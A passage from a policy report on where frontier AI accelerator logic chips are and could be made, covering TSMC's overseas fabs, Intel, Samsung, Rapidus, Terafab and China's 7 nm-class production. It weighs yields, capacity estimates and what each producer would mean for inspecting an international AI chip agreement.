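That suggests a larger cost gap than the IDC analyst's "over 20%" for chips made in the US. If TSMC's margin in Taiwan is about 68%, a wafer that sells for $100 costs $32 to make. If it cost 20% more, or about $38, the margin on that wafer would fall by about 6 points. For this to lower the company's overall margin by 2 points, around 30% of its revenue would have to come from the new foreign fabs, and the real share is clearly far smaller. Fabs that are starting up spread heavy depreciation over few wafers, so the gap should narrow as their output rises. Low yield doesn't seem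 to be the cause, since Wei said in January that defect density in Arizona was almost equal to Taiwan's.

These costs give TSMC a reason to build most new capacity in Taiwan, but they are unlikely to stop its expansion abroad while demand and margins stay high.

### The share of capacity outside Taiwan

TSMC says about 30% of its capacity at 2 nm and below will be in Arizona once all the planned fabs are complete, but it gives no date. The figure excludes 3 and 5 nm, where Taiwan already has a large base. TSMC gave the same 30% when it planned six wafer fabs and two packaging plants in Arizona. The City of Phoenix's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona* repeats it for a plan that now has 12 facilities. Either TSMC's plans for Taiwan have grown at a similar rate, or nobody has updated the number. The city also describes the four additional plants as 2 nm fabs, whereas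 Wei agreed with an analyst that his "four or more" included packaging.

TrendForce independently estimated in March 2025 that the US would have 22% of the world's advanced capacity by 2030. The estimate covers every company with fabs in the US, including Intel and Samsung, but predates TSMC's latest investment. TrendForce expected the three Arizona fabs announced in March 2025 to start mass production only after 2030.

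Neither figure gives the share of TSMC's capacity at 5 nm and below that is outside Taiwan, but counting fab phases gives a rough estimate. The 2028 count below includes the two new Tainan fabs and assumes that four to six more 2 nm and A14 phases open in Taiwan. The 2030 count assumes that eight or nine of the 13 planned Taiwanese plants are wafer fabs and that TSMC may add a few more. The total outside Taiwan in 2030 depends mainly on whether the fourth Arizona fab, and possibly a fifth, opens by then.

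| End of year | Phases in Taiwan | Phases abroad | Share abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 11–13 | 1 | 7–8% |
| 2028 | 17–21 | 3 | 12–15% |
| 2030 | 20–25 | 4–6 | 14–23% |

The shares are probably somewhat lower when measured in wafers. The 20,000 wafers per month that TSMC originally planned for its first Arizona fab is small for a leading-edge phase, and the second Kumamoto fab will still be increasing production at the end of 2028. A reasonable estimate is 10–15% in 2028 and 15–20% in 2030. To reach 30% by 2030, TSMC would have to open several Arizona fabs much faster than it opened the first two.

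### One company, several governments

TSMC's expansion abroad is fairly easy to keep track of. The company plans capacity centrally and can move orders between fabs that run the same node, so it needs comparable records of what each one makes. If an agreement made the parent company the declarant, inspectors could check the fabs in Tainan, Phoenix and Kumamoto against one another. If fabs on the same node had similar yields, one that reported far more scrap than the others would attract attention, because some of the "scrap" might be working dies that someone had diverted.

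Access to the plants is harder to arrange, because a company can't admit international inspectors without its host government's consent. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear plants under agreements with states, not with the companies that operate them. It also inspects plants in Taiwan, which isn't a member, under an arrangement that includes the United States. A government could agree to declarations but refuse visits, or exclude buildings that make chips for its military. If the US did this in 2030, inspectors might be unable to enter fabs with around 15% of TSMC's advanced capacity. They could still count dies from Arizona that TSMC sent to Taiwan for packaging, but not those it packaged in the US.

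The effect of the new fabs on an AI chip agreement depends on which governments they add. Such an agreement would hardly work without the US, where most of the designers and their largest customers are, so US consent was already necessary before TSMC built anything in Arizona. TSMC's current plans for advanced chips would add only one new government by 2030, Japan's. That is a small complication for a large increase in capacity, and a much smaller one than adding a rival company with its own records in a country outside the agreement.

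One company's records may not always cover all of TSMC's production. TSMC is assessing sites in Texas and discussing whether it could use capacity at Terafab, Elon Musk's planned chip project. 张 reports that Wei said various arrangements were possible but TSMC would have to operate any such fab. If TSMC ran a plant that another company owned, an agreement would need to specify which company had to declare it.

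## Intel, Samsung, Rapidus and Terafab

TSMC's foreign fabs add sites, but the same company would declare them. A rival that won large accelerator orders would add both sites and another declaring company, with production records separate from TSMC's. Outside China, the four possible rivals are Intel and Samsung, which already run advanced fabs; Rapidus, which has a pilot line in northern Japan; and Terafab, a huge plant that Elon Musk's companies plan to build in Texas.

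| | Advanced logic fabs | Newest process | Reported yield | AI accelerators with HBM | Earliest realistic date for large volumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | Arizona, Oregon, Ireland | 18A, in volume production | 70% (November 2026) | None known on 18A | 2028–2029 |
| Samsung | South Korea; Taylor, Texas | 2 nm | 55–60% (November 2025) | A few small designers' chips | About 2028 |
| Rapidus | Chitose, Japan | 2 nm, pilot line only | Unpublished | None | 2029–2030 |
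| Terafab | Grimes County, Texas (planned) | Intel's 14A, if the two sides agree | None | None | 2030 or later |

The dates in the last column are estimates.

### Intel

Intel names its newest nodes in angstroms, or tenths of a nanometer, so 18A stands for 1.8 nm. 18A competes with TSMC's 2 nm node. In an 18A transistor, the gate that switches the current on and off surrounds the channel, which reduces leakage. Power reaches the transistors from the back of the wafer, which leaves more room for signal wires on the front.

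18A-P is an improved version of 18A, and customers can reuse 18A designs on it. It performs 9% better at the same power and has 20–40% better thermal resistance, according to 中财网's *英特尔18A良率提升成本下降 获微软订单股价反弹* (2026). Better cooling is especially useful for accelerators, which run much hotter than laptop chips. Intel hopes 14A, its next full node, will attract a wide range of outside customers.

The main 18A fab is Fab 52 in Chandler, Arizona, less than an hour's drive from TSMC's Phoenix site. Intel developed the process in Oregon. In July 2026, *Intel 18A wafer-to-wafer yield issues fixed, report claims* (Shilov, 2026) described a report that production was up to 15,000 wafers per month "at both sites", presumably Arizona and Oregon. It isn't clear whether that is the combined figure, which would be 180,000 wafers a year, or the figure for each site, which would bring the total to 360,000.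 The four big US designers used about 400,000 wafers for all their accelerators in 2025, so Intel's 18A capacity is already significant, but Intel uses it for products other than AI accelerators.

Intel's fab in Leixlip, Ireland, makes chips on Intel 4 and Intel 3, older EUV nodes roughly comparable to TSMC's 5 nm and 3 nm families. It has no known accelerator customers. An agreement covering every fab able to make frontier dies, rather than only those that do, would include Leixlip and add Ireland as a host state.

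Intel is building two fabs in Ohio, but in February 2025 it postponed the first opening to 2030 or 2031. Later that year it dropped its plans for Germany and Poland. James (2026) notes in *Intel's fab roadmap examined* that Intel cancelled fabs in three countries and then ran out of capacity. Intel is now spending heavily again. In July it raised its planned capital spending for 2026 to more than $20 billion and forecast much more for 2027, mostly in the US. It has also raised $23 billion by selling shares. Intel could use some of this money to open the Ohio fabs sooner, but equipping its Arizona buildings would add capacity faster.

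Ownership is another complication. Brookfield, a Canadian investment company, agreed in 2022 to provide 49% of the money for Intel's two new Arizona fabs, and the US government took a stake of about 10% in Intel itself in August 2025. Requiring the operator to declare each fab would avoid most arguments about who has to report. But one of the governments enforcing the agreement would still own part of a company that had to comply with it.

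Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, said in November 2026 that yield on the company's 18A process had reached 70%. 快科技's *英特尔CEO确认：Intel 18A良品率已提升至70% 符合全新制程爬坡阶段预期* (2026) points out that Tan didn't specify the kind of yield. People in the industry usually mean functional yield, the share of dies that pass basic electrical tests. Some of those dies will still be too slow or use too much power to sell at full price.

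Die size matters even more. Most 18A wafers carry PC processors, whose 18A die measures about 1 cm². If the 70% yield refers to a die of that size, the random-defect model used earlier gives about 0.36 defects per cm². The same process would then yield 49% on a 2 cm² die and only 6% on an 8 cm² accelerator die. Actual yields would be higher, because defects tend to cluster and accelerators have spare circuits. Still, 18A is probably not ready for the largest dies. A designer could instead divide an accelerator into several small dies, test them and join only the good ones.

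Rumors about Intel's yield have been unreliable. In July, TechNews' *AMD 也下單？* (2026) relayed a claim, which people online attributed to the investment bank KeyBanc, that 18A had reached 85% yield and won orders from AMD, Nvidia and OpenAI. Four months later, Tan gave the lower figure and said that Intel had only just signed its first 18A customer.

Tan didn't name that customer, but Intel's chief technology officer later said it would use 18A-P (Stan 2026, *Intel signs its first outside 18A customer*). It may not be the first outside customer, since the Japanese chip designer Socionext said in August that it would develop chips on 18A-P, and Intel hasn't explained the discrepancy. Apple will also use 18A-P for Mac processors, according to unconfirmed reports. None of this is evidence that any customer will use 18A-P for AI accelerators.

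The timing fits Intel's forecast in its *1Q2026 Earnings Call* (2026) that early design commitments would come between the second half of 2026 and the first half of 2027. If a designer needs two to three years to go from choosing a foundry to shipping in volume, a customer that signed in November 2026 would ship in volume in late 2028 or 2029, though it could be sooner if the design was already well advanced. 18A-P entered risk production only in June 2026.

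14A will take longer. In *CEO/CFO Earnings Call Comments*, Tan and Zinsner (2026) scheduled risk production for Intel's own products for the second half of 2027 and high-volume production for 2028. TechNews (2026) gave a later estimate of 2029 in the headline of *英特爾先進製程傳報捷，Intel 18A 製程良率提升，Intel 14A 估 2029 年量產*. In October, Intel released version 0.9 of the 14A design kit, which is close enough to final for customers to start designing products. Intel did not name a new high-volume outside customer for 14A when it reported results that month (Blackwood, 2026, *Intel’s Q3’26 financial results*).

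Intel could also make its own accelerators, but so far it has either bought the logic dies from another manufacturer or not used HBM. TSMC made the dies for Gaudi 3, Intel's previous data-center accelerator. Intel's next AI chip, the GPU D-Series, uses a cheaper type of memory than HBM, at least in the version announced in 2025. That version would fall outside this report's definition of a frontier AI chip, wherever Intel makes it.

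Outside customers must also compete with Intel's own products for wafers. Server processors are selling faster than Intel can make them, and Tan has called increasing their supply the immediate priority. Intel makes some of these processors on 18A, but it expects weak PC sales until at least mid-2027, which could free some 18A capacity.

Intel's foundry division lost $2.4 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $2.1 billion in the second. By then it had lost money for ten straight quarters, a total of $28 billion since the start of 2024 (marklapedus, 2026, *Intel Posts Results, Losses Mount For Foundry Unit*). The loss shrank to $1.9 billion in the third quarter, while the cost of making 18A chips fell by 40% (Hsiao, 2026, *Intel slashes 18A costs by 40% as foundry posts US$1.9 billion loss*).

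The division had revenue of $6.7 billion in the third quarter, nearly all of it from other parts of Intel. Outside customers paid $411 million, or 6% of the total, including payments for packaging and testing. TSMC takes in more than that in a day. Revenue from outside customers is growing, from $22 million in the second quarter of 2025 to $293 million a year later.

Losses on this scale would have put most foundries out of business. Intel can sustain them because its own processors fill its fabs and the US government wants it to survive. It will very likely keep making advanced logic chips. It can become an important maker of accelerators only if a large AI chip designer chooses its 18A-P or 14A process, and no designer has publicly done so.

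### Samsung

Samsung would be a declarant today, and South Korea a host state, even if Samsung made no logic chips, because it is one of the three HBM suppliers. Its main advanced logic lines are in Hwaseong and Pyeongtaek, south of Seoul. If Samsung won large accelerator orders, an agreement would have to cover more of its buildings, perhaps including its fab in Taylor, Texas, but no new company or government.

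Samsung has struggled more with yield and customers than with technology. In June 2022 it became the first company to produce 3 nm chips, about half a year before TSMC, and the first to use transistors with a gate on all sides. But yields were poor, and the big chip designers stayed with TSMC. Samsung's foundry business is now barely larger than that of China's SMIC.

Samsung began 2 nm production in 2025 with a processor for its own phones. By November its yield had reached 55–60%, and the company was aiming for 70% by the end of the year, according to industry sources cited by Chosun Biz and relayed by TrendForce (2025). Samsung postponed its 1.4 nm process from 2027 to 2029 to concentrate on 2 nm. The yield figure is a year old and, as with Intel's, the die size is uncertain. If TSMC had an 80% yield on a comparable die, Samsung would have had to charge 25–31% less per wafer to match TSMC's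 cost per good die.

Samsung announced its fab in Taylor, Texas, in November 2021 and planned to start production in the second half of 2024. It delayed the start to 2026, mainly because it had too few orders, and changed the planned node from 4 nm to 2 nm. The US government had offered Samsung up to $6.4 billion for its Texas projects, but cut this to about $4.7 billion when Samsung reduced its plans.

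In July 2025, Samsung disclosed the order that its Taylor fab needed, a $16.5 billion contract that runs to the end of 2033. Musk said the customer was Tesla and the product was AI6, a future chip for cars and robots. Spread evenly, the contract is worth about $2 billion a year, which at $20,000 per wafer would pay for around 100,000 wafers a year, or 8,000 per month. That would occupy about a fifth of a large fab, enough to justify installing equipment but not to fill the fab. Musk said actual output would probably be several times higher.

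The contract gives Samsung a steady supply of wafers to learn from, which its 3 nm process lacked. It doesn't necessarily make Taylor a frontier AI chip plant. Tesla's car processors have used ordinary memory, and an AI6 without HBM would fall outside the definition. But Musk has suggested putting many AI6 chips on one board to train AI models. A scope threshold based only on HBM would exclude such a system, while one based on computing power might include every robotaxi chip.

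**Data-center chips.** Samsung already makes small numbers of accelerators that meet the definition. In 2025 the South Korean start-up Rebellions showed a chip that combines four of Samsung's 4 nm dies with HBM. The Japanese company Preferred Networks chose Samsung's 2 nm process for an AI chip in 2024. The US designer Groq chose Samsung's 4 nm process in 2023, but its chips store data in memory on the processor die instead of HBM.

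None of these orders is nearly as large as Nvidia's or Google's, but Samsung has two advantages over the other three challengers. It has run 4 nm and 5 nm lines for years, so a designer that wants a mature process doesn't have to wait for 2 nm yields to improve. It can also supply the logic, HBM and packaging together, which is attractive when all three are scarce.

An accelerator that Samsung made entirely in-house would be harder to verify. When TSMC packages HBM from SK Hynix, inspectors can compare one company's shipments with the other's receipts. Samsung would hold all the records of its logic dies, memory stacks and finished units, so inspectors would have to rely more on counts at the plants or on buyers' records.

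Samsung's memory business could also hold its foundry back. The two compete for EUV machines, engineers and building space, and memory orders are now growing so quickly that foundry customers may not get priority.

### Rapidus

Eight Japanese companies, including Toyota, Sony and SoftBank, founded Rapidus in 2022 to make the newest generation of chips in Japan. It has not begun commercial production. Its only fab is in Chitose, Hokkaido.

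Rapidus's 2 nm process comes from IBM, which showed a 2 nm test chip in 2021 and agreed in 2022 to develop the technology for production with Rapidus. IBM had transferred its chip plants to GlobalFoundries years before, so it had never made 2 nm chips in volume. Rapidus sent engineers to IBM's research site in Albany, New York, and started its pilot line in Chitose in April 2025.

Development went quickly at first. Work that had taken about a year and a half in Albany took less than two months in Chitose, according to a report relayed by TrendForce. Some of that speed must have come from repeating steps whose outcome the engineers already knew. Chiang reported in *Rapidus scales back US 2nm R&D early, raising timeline and funding concerns* that by March 2026 Rapidus was scaling back its US research earlier than planned because of limited funds and schedule pressure.

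In November 2026, people familiar with Rapidus said it had not yet made working SRAM cells, according to AiSeek's *Rapidus risks missing its March 2028 mass-production target after SRAM setback* (2026). It had needed them by the summer to stay on schedule. SRAM is the fast memory inside a processor, separate from the HBM beside it, and Rapidus can't make any useful processor without it. Each cell usually has six transistors, packed as tightly as the process allows, and a processor contains many millions of cells. Foundries therefore use large arrays of SRAM to find and fix defects in a new process.

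Rapidus responded that it was still working to start volume production in the second half of its 2027 fiscal year, between October 2027 and March 2028. It declined to discuss its research, according to EconoTimes' *Rapidus Says It Is Still Targeting Fiscal 2027 Mass Production* (2026). The report about SRAM relied on anonymous sources, but Rapidus didn't deny it.

**The delay to AI chips.** On December 3, Nikkei reported that Rapidus would start with standard chips in that period. High-performance chips for AI data centers would follow in fiscal 2028, which begins in April 2028, or later (Faisal, 2026, *Rapidus Delays Mass Production of High-End AI Chips to 2028*). Rapidus confirmed the change the same day, according to a Reuters report summarized in 凤凰网科技's *日本“全村希望” Rapidus宣布推迟尖端芯片生产* (2026).

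Nikkei traced the delay to the process design kits. Rapidus had planned to release two in fiscal 2026, one for chips in cars and robots and one for AI data centers. Both cover the same 2 nm process, but the AI kit is for more complex circuits, and Rapidus has to revise it heavily because customers now want more performance. According to Global Times (2026), Nikkei also found that improvements to the on-chip memory cells were well behind schedule and that yields would take time to rise even after production began.

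Rapidus blames the delay on its customers' growing demands, which is plausible, since AI designs are changing fast. But the trouble with SRAM suggests that the process is late too. Starting with easier chips is sensible, and TSMC also introduces products in stages. For AI designers, however, the useful date has moved from early 2028 to between April 2028 and March 2029 at best. Rapidus would still need to improve its yield after that, so large volumes before 2029 are unlikely.

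In April 2026 the Japanese government approved another ¥631.5 billion for Rapidus, bringing its total support to about ¥2.4 trillion (roughly $15 billion), according to TrendForce's *Rapidus Reportedly Launches Back-End Prototype Line* (2026). Rapidus estimates that reaching volume production will cost around ¥5 trillion, so it needs about ¥2.6 trillion more from investors, lenders or the state.

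Customers are harder to find. Rapidus's chief executive, Atsuyoshi Koike, said in April 2025 that the company was in talks with Apple, Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Facebook (Reuters, *Japan's Rapidus in talks with Apple, Google to mass-produce chips, Nikkei reports*). *Rapidus fab roadmap examined* (James, 2026) found that by July 2026 Rapidus had about 60 potential customers, but none had committed to buying large volumes. The December delay gives potential customers another reason to wait.

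Rapidus plans to start with about 6,000 wafers per month and increase that to 25,000. This is small by TSMC's standards, but accelerators need relatively few wafers. If Rapidus used all of its initial capacity for large accelerator dies, with 60 to a wafer and a 50% yield, it would make about 2.2 million good dies a year, enough for more than a million accelerators with two dies each. An agreement that exempted fabs with low wafer capacity could therefore miss a lot of AI computing power.

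Japan will host frontier logic production even without Rapidus if TSMC's second Kumamoto fab makes AI chips. The Japanese government sees no direct conflict between the two projects because it expects their chips to have different uses. Rapidus is also designing production lines for a second fab that would make 1.4 nm chips, but it first has to show that it can make 2 nm chips.

### Terafab

Terafab is a joint project of SpaceX and Tesla, both led by Musk. It involves two sites, though news coverage often treats it as one factory. A research site in Austin would develop and test chipmaking on a small scale. The production plant would be in Grimes County, roughly 70 miles outside Houston. An agreement would probably need to cover only the production plant, unless the Austin site began to make chips for data centers.

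In August 2026 SpaceX announced an initial investment of $16.8 billion in a chip plant in Grimes County, Texas. According to Evertiq's *SpaceX, Tesla to initially spend $16.8 billion on Texas chip plant* (2026), the plant would make logic and memory chips, then package and test them. It would have more than 100 million square feet of manufacturing space and at least 3,000 workers. Some chips would go into Tesla's robots and self-driving cars, and others into data centers that SpaceX wants to put in orbit. These are plans, and the companies have not shown a working fab or any output.

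Terafab's initial investment of $16.8 billion doesn't match its plan. It is less than the cost of one large fab for 3 nm or 2 nm logic, and Terafab is supposed to make memory and packages as well. Spread over 100 million square feet, it comes to $168 per square foot, which is closer to the cost of a warehouse than of a chip plant. The investment covers only a first phase, and a later expansion could cost much more, according to ABC News' *What to know about Elon Musk's massive $16.8 billion chip factory* (2026). The first phase might therefore be a single modest fab.

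SpaceX expects the two companies to need more than 1 terawatt of computing hardware. If that meant 1 terawatt of new chips every year, at 1.4 kilowatts per accelerator, they would need about 700 million accelerators a year. With two large dies per accelerator and 48 good dies per wafer, this would take around 30 million wafers, nearly eight times the world's output at 3 to 5 nm in 2025. More than 60 large fabs, each with about 15 EUV machines, would have to run at full capacity. ASML hopes to be able to build about 110 of these machines in 2028, for all its customers. No plant in Grimes County could meet such a target this decade, but one that met 1% of it would make 7 million accelerators a year.

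Terafab also has no proven process of its own. Tesla has chosen Intel's 14A, according to 中财网, but the two companies have not completed an agreement. Intel doesn't plan high-volume production of 14A in its own fabs until 2028, and would then have to help transfer the process to a new plant. TSMC took about four and a half years to get from announcing its first Arizona fab to volume production, even though it already knew how to make the chips. At that pace, the Grimes County fab would reach volume production in early 2031.

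One reason to take Terafab seriously is that it would have guaranteed customers, because SpaceX and Tesla expect to use the chips themselves. Fixed costs and uncertain orders drove most companies out of advanced chipmaking, and Rapidus faces the same problem now. SpaceX and Tesla, which had a combined market value of more than $3 trillion in August, could accept low yields and high costs for longer than an independent foundry. They could also keep buying from TSMC and Samsung while their own plant improved.

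SpaceX or Tesla might not be the declarant. Intel might operate the 14A lines, and TSMC might run part of the plant. If an experienced foundry ran the plant, production would probably start sooner and the records would be easier to compare with those from its other fabs. If Musk's companies ran it, one group would make the logic, memory and packages and use the finished chips. That group might sell nothing to outside buyers, so customs and sales records would be of little use for checking its declarations.

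### Which would matter first

A new producer matters once it makes more than about 5% of the world's frontier accelerators, because a list of declared sites that left it out would cover less than 95% of output. For logic, 5% of the four big designers' use in 2025 was about 20,000 wafers, or fewer than 1,700 per month. Even if use has tripled since, 5,000 wafers per month would be enough to reach 5%. Intel already exceeds that level on 18A, and Rapidus plans to start above it. Yield and customers are therefore better guides than planned capacity to the order in which new producers will start to matter.

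1. **Samsung** is the closest. It already makes small numbers of qualifying accelerators on a mature node, Tesla's order will help it improve 2 nm yields, and it can offer HBM in the same deal. One large order from a major designer could take it past 5% by about 2028. The effect on an agreement would be modest because Samsung would already have to declare its HBM plants.

2. **Intel** is probably a year or so behind. It has more 2 nm-class capacity than the other three are known to have, but it needs most of it for its own processors, and its first outside 18A customer has only just signed. Intel could become a declarant sooner through packaging, since Microsoft has agreed to use its EMIB technology, as Shilov (2026), in *Intel 18A yields hit 70% as company signs Microsoft as EMIB customer*, reported.

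3. **Rapidus** comes third because it has a building, EUV machines and a pilot line, which Terafab lacks. It still needs working memory cells, a finished design kit for AI chips and a large customer. All three could arrive by 2029, but another delay of a year would surprise nobody.

4. **Terafab** is last, and its position is the least certain. If SpaceX and Tesla build even a small part of what they have announced, they could overtake Rapidus within a year or two of opening, because they wouldn't have to look for buyers. A signed 14A agreement and firm orders for EUV machines would be much better evidence of progress than a larger investment figure.

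## China's advanced logic fabs

SMIC, China's largest foundry, has never had an EUV machine, yet it makes 7 nm-class phone processors and AI accelerators. The accelerators fall just outside this report's definition of a frontier chip, which starts at the 5 nm family. They are still the main alternative to Nvidia's chips in China, and the companies that make them publish very little about where they are made.

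### Making 7 nm chips without EUV

SMIC prints its chips with deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. Its best machines are ASML's immersion scanners, which use light with a wavelength of 193 nm and keep a film of water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image. A simple formula gives the tightest pattern that one exposure can print:

Minimum pitch = 2 × k × λ / NA

The pitch is the distance from one line to the next, λ is the wavelength, and NA describes how wide a cone of light the lens can handle. The factor k depends on the process and can't go below 0.25. With λ = 193 nm and NA = 1.35, the pitch limit is about 71 nm in theory and nearer 80 nm in practice. The tightest wires in SMIC's newest known process have a pitch of 32.5 nm.

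SMIC makes fine features by patterning a layer several times. In double patterning, a scanner prints temporary lines, for example 80 nm apart, which are then coated with a thin film. Etching removes the film everywhere except on the two sides of each line. Engineers then dissolve the temporary lines, leaving strips of film 40 nm apart that guide the final etch. Quadruple patterning repeats the process, using the strips as the next set of temporary lines. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, worked out that SMIC uses quadruple patterning to form its transistor fins, starting from lines 128 nm apart and ending with fins 32 nm apart.

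This method only makes long parallel lines, so the scanner has to print more patterns to cut them into useful pieces. Each new pattern must line up with the earlier ones to within a few nanometers, and an uneven film also shifts the lines. Small losses compound, so 50 extra steps that each spoiled 0.5% of the dies would ruin 22% of them in total. Extra passes also reduce output, because a layer that goes through the scanner three times uses three times as much scanner time. SMIC can't easily solve these problems by buying more or better scanners, since export controls cover many immersion machines as well as EUV. It makes its newest chips with equipment bought before 2022 and some Chinese tools, according to 3DTested.

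### What N+3 achieved

SMIC has three generations of 7 nm-class technology, called N+1, N+2 and N+3. Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor is made with N+3, the newest. Ahmad and Wagner of the research firm SemiAnalysis cut the chip open and measured its transistors and wiring under an electron microscope. They compared the measurements with those of a phone chip made on TSMC's 6 nm process and with published data for newer nodes.

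| Process | EUV | Million transistors per mm² |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC 6 nm | Yes | 108 |
| SMIC N+3 | No | 113 |
| TSMC 5 nm | Yes | About 138 |
| Intel 18A, densest version | Yes | About 184 |

SMIC has matched TSMC's 6 nm density without EUV, which is a real achievement. Intel's 18A still fits in far more transistors overall. Some headlines noted that SMIC's tightest wires are closer together than the 36 nm wires in 18A processors, but that comparison is misleading because it covers only the shortest wires.

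The performance gap is wider. The Kirin 9030 is about as fast as leading Android phones from three years earlier. Its fastest core draws 4.5 watts, while Apple's low-power core does 20% more work on 1 watt, making it more than five times as efficient. Some of that difference comes from Huawei's core design rather than SMIC's process. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis* also puts N+3 well short of the 5 nm processes that TSMC and Samsung sell. Huawei has since released the Kirin 9050 Pro, so SMIC may already have improved on these results.

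A good phone chip is weak evidence that SMIC can make good accelerators on the same process, because accelerator dies are much larger. The Kirin die is about 1.4 cm², while the die in Huawei's Ascend 910B accelerator is about 6.5 cm². In the random-defect model used earlier, a process that yielded 77% on the Kirin would yield only 30% on the larger die. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (March 2026) concluded that low yields would rule out N+3 for large data-center chips. However, Tom's Hardware reports that SMIC makes Huawei's Ascend 950PR on N+3 and that Huawei aimed to produce about 750,000 of them in 2026. Both could be right if Huawei is willing to throw away most of its dies, as it might well be without access to TSMC.

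Ahmad and Wagner also sketch two hypothetical successors. N+4 could reach the density of TSMC's 5 nm process, but it would need quadruple patterning on more layers and would be a harder step than the one from N+2 to N+3. N+5, with power wiring on the back of the wafer, could approach the density of the less dense version of 18A, at a much higher cost. Huawei instead plans to split one processor across two or more stacked dies, a design it calls LogicFolding. On its roadmap, density reaches 295 million transistors per mm² by 2031, but that figure counts every layer in the stack. Measured the same way, AMD's MI450X would already reach 460 million.

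An agreement limited to fabs "at 5 nm and below" might not cover N+4, because node names are only labels and SMIC could reasonably describe the process as an improved 7 nm. A threshold based on measured transistor density would avoid that argument, though inspectors would need sample chips to apply it.

### Known and reported fabs

| Fab | Reported status | Main evidence | What is uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
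| SMIC South, Shanghai | Making 7 nm-class chips | Teardowns of Huawei chips; US letters to suppliers | How many buildings, and their output |
| SMIC's other 12-inch fabs, including Beijing and Shenzhen | No confirmed 7 nm production | Company filings list the fabs | Whether any of them handles part of the work |
| Hua Hong Fab 6, Shanghai | Preparing 7 nm production | Unnamed sources; US letters to suppliers | Whether volume production has begun |
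| Hua Hong Fab 8a | Probably under construction | Unnamed sources; US letters to suppliers | Node and opening date |
| Huawei, Guanlan district, Shenzhen | Reportedly built for 7 nm phone and AI chips | Satellite images; unnamed sources | Whether it is making them, and how many |

The evidence is strongest for SMIC, because anyone can buy a Huawei phone and examine the SMIC chip inside. A teardown identifies the manufacturing process but not the fab, and SMIC doesn't publicly say where it makes 7 nm chips. The US government has focused on SMIC South, and in late 2023 it told American suppliers to stop shipping to the plant.

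**Hua Hong**, China's second-largest foundry group, is the best-documented newcomer. In March 2026, four people told Reuters that the group's contract chipmaking business, Huali, was preparing a 7 nm process at Fab 6 (Dawn, *China chipmaker readies 7 nm production as Beijing ramps up self-sufficiency drive*, 2026). Huali planned to reach a capacity of a few thousand wafers per month by the end of the year. Biren, a Chinese AI chip designer that lost access to TSMC after the US blacklisted it in 2023, was already using the line for a test design. Huali's website lists Fab 6 as making 22 and 28 nm chips.

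The following month, the US Commerce Department sent letters to Lam Research, Applied Materials, KLA and other companies to stop their shipments to Fab 6 and Fab 8a. TrendForce's *U.S. Reportedly Moves to Block Chip Tool Shipments to China No.2 Foundry* (2026) notes that Fab 8a doesn't appear on Huali's website. US officials evidently took the reports seriously, but they may have been acting on suspicion.

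It is also unclear where Hua Hong got the process, and Reuters couldn't find out. Ahmad and Wagner write that SMIC is licensing N+2 and N+3 to Hua Hong because the government told it to. heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production* calls it plausible that Hua Hong is adopting SMIC's process but doesn't confirm it. If SMIC has shared its process, Hua Hong can skip much of the slow learning that normally protects a leading foundry from competitors. Unlike TSMC's customers, a government can order such a transfer.

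**Huawei.** In May 2025 the Financial Times published satellite images of three new chip plants in Guanlan. It said Huawei ran one of them itself, and linked the other two to SiCarrier, a toolmaker, and SwaySure, a memory company. Satellite images can show that a plant exists and roughly how large it is, but not which node it runs. In later reports, heise online describes Huawei as reportedly running its own plants, partly with SMIC, and FACTA's *AI半導体量産に走る「ファーウェイ」* (2026) says Huawei has begun setting up production sites. The Decoder cites a SemiAnalysis forecast that Huawei's plants could match or overtake SMIC's capacity by 2026, but there is no public evidence that they have.

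China therefore has one confirmed producer of 7 nm-class logic, a second company that is at least close to producing it, and probably a third producer. Mergers could reduce the number of legal entities even as the number of sites rises. Tom's Hardware reports that Hua Hong is buying control of Huali and that SMIC is consolidating in a similar way.

### How much China can make

Estimates of China's 7 nm-class capacity differ by a factor of more than two even for the recent past.

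- SemiAnalysis gives what it calls a conservative figure for SMIC at 7 nm and below: 45,000 wafers per month at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027.
- Nikkei's sources put national output in early 2026 at under 20,000 wafers, presumably per month. They said that China wanted to reach 100,000 within one to two years, according to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026).
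- Morgan Stanley expected SMIC to produce only 7,000 wafers per month of AI chips in 2025, with a yield of 30% by the end of the year. Wccftech's *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC’s Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%* took these figures from part of a report that somebody had posted on social media.

| Estimate | What it counts | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | SMIC capacity | 45,000 | 60,000 | 80,000 | – |
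| Nikkei's sources | National output, then a target | – | Under 20,000 | 100,000 at the earliest | 100,000 at the latest |
| Morgan Stanley | SMIC's AI wafers only | 7,000 | – | – | – |

Much of the disagreement arises because the estimates measure different things. Morgan Stanley leaves out phone chips, which are made on the same lines. SemiAnalysis estimates capacity, while Nikkei's low figure is for output, which can take many months to reach capacity on a new line. Capacity also depends on the process when a fab relies on multiple patterning. If SMIC moves a line from N+2 to N+3, each wafer needs more passes through the same scanners, so the line's capacity drops.

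Nikkei's sources also mentioned a plan to add 500,000 wafers of capacity by 2030. The whole world used only roughly 320,000 wafers per month at 3 to 5 nm in 2025, so the plan either includes much older nodes or is not a serious forecast. Reasonable ranges for 7 nm-class logic from all Chinese fabs seem to be 30,000–65,000 wafers per month at the end of 2026 and 60,000–110,000 at the end of 2028.

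Converting wafer counts to accelerator counts adds more uncertainty. A wafer holds about 80 dies the size of the Ascend 910B's, and each Ascend 910C uses two of them. About 75% of 910Cs survived packaging, according to industry sources quoted in Wccftech's *China’s Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions*. At Morgan Stanley's 7,000 wafers per month and a 30% yield, SMIC could supply about 760,000 finished 910Cs a year. At 20,000 wafers per month and a 50% yield, the total would be 3.6 million.

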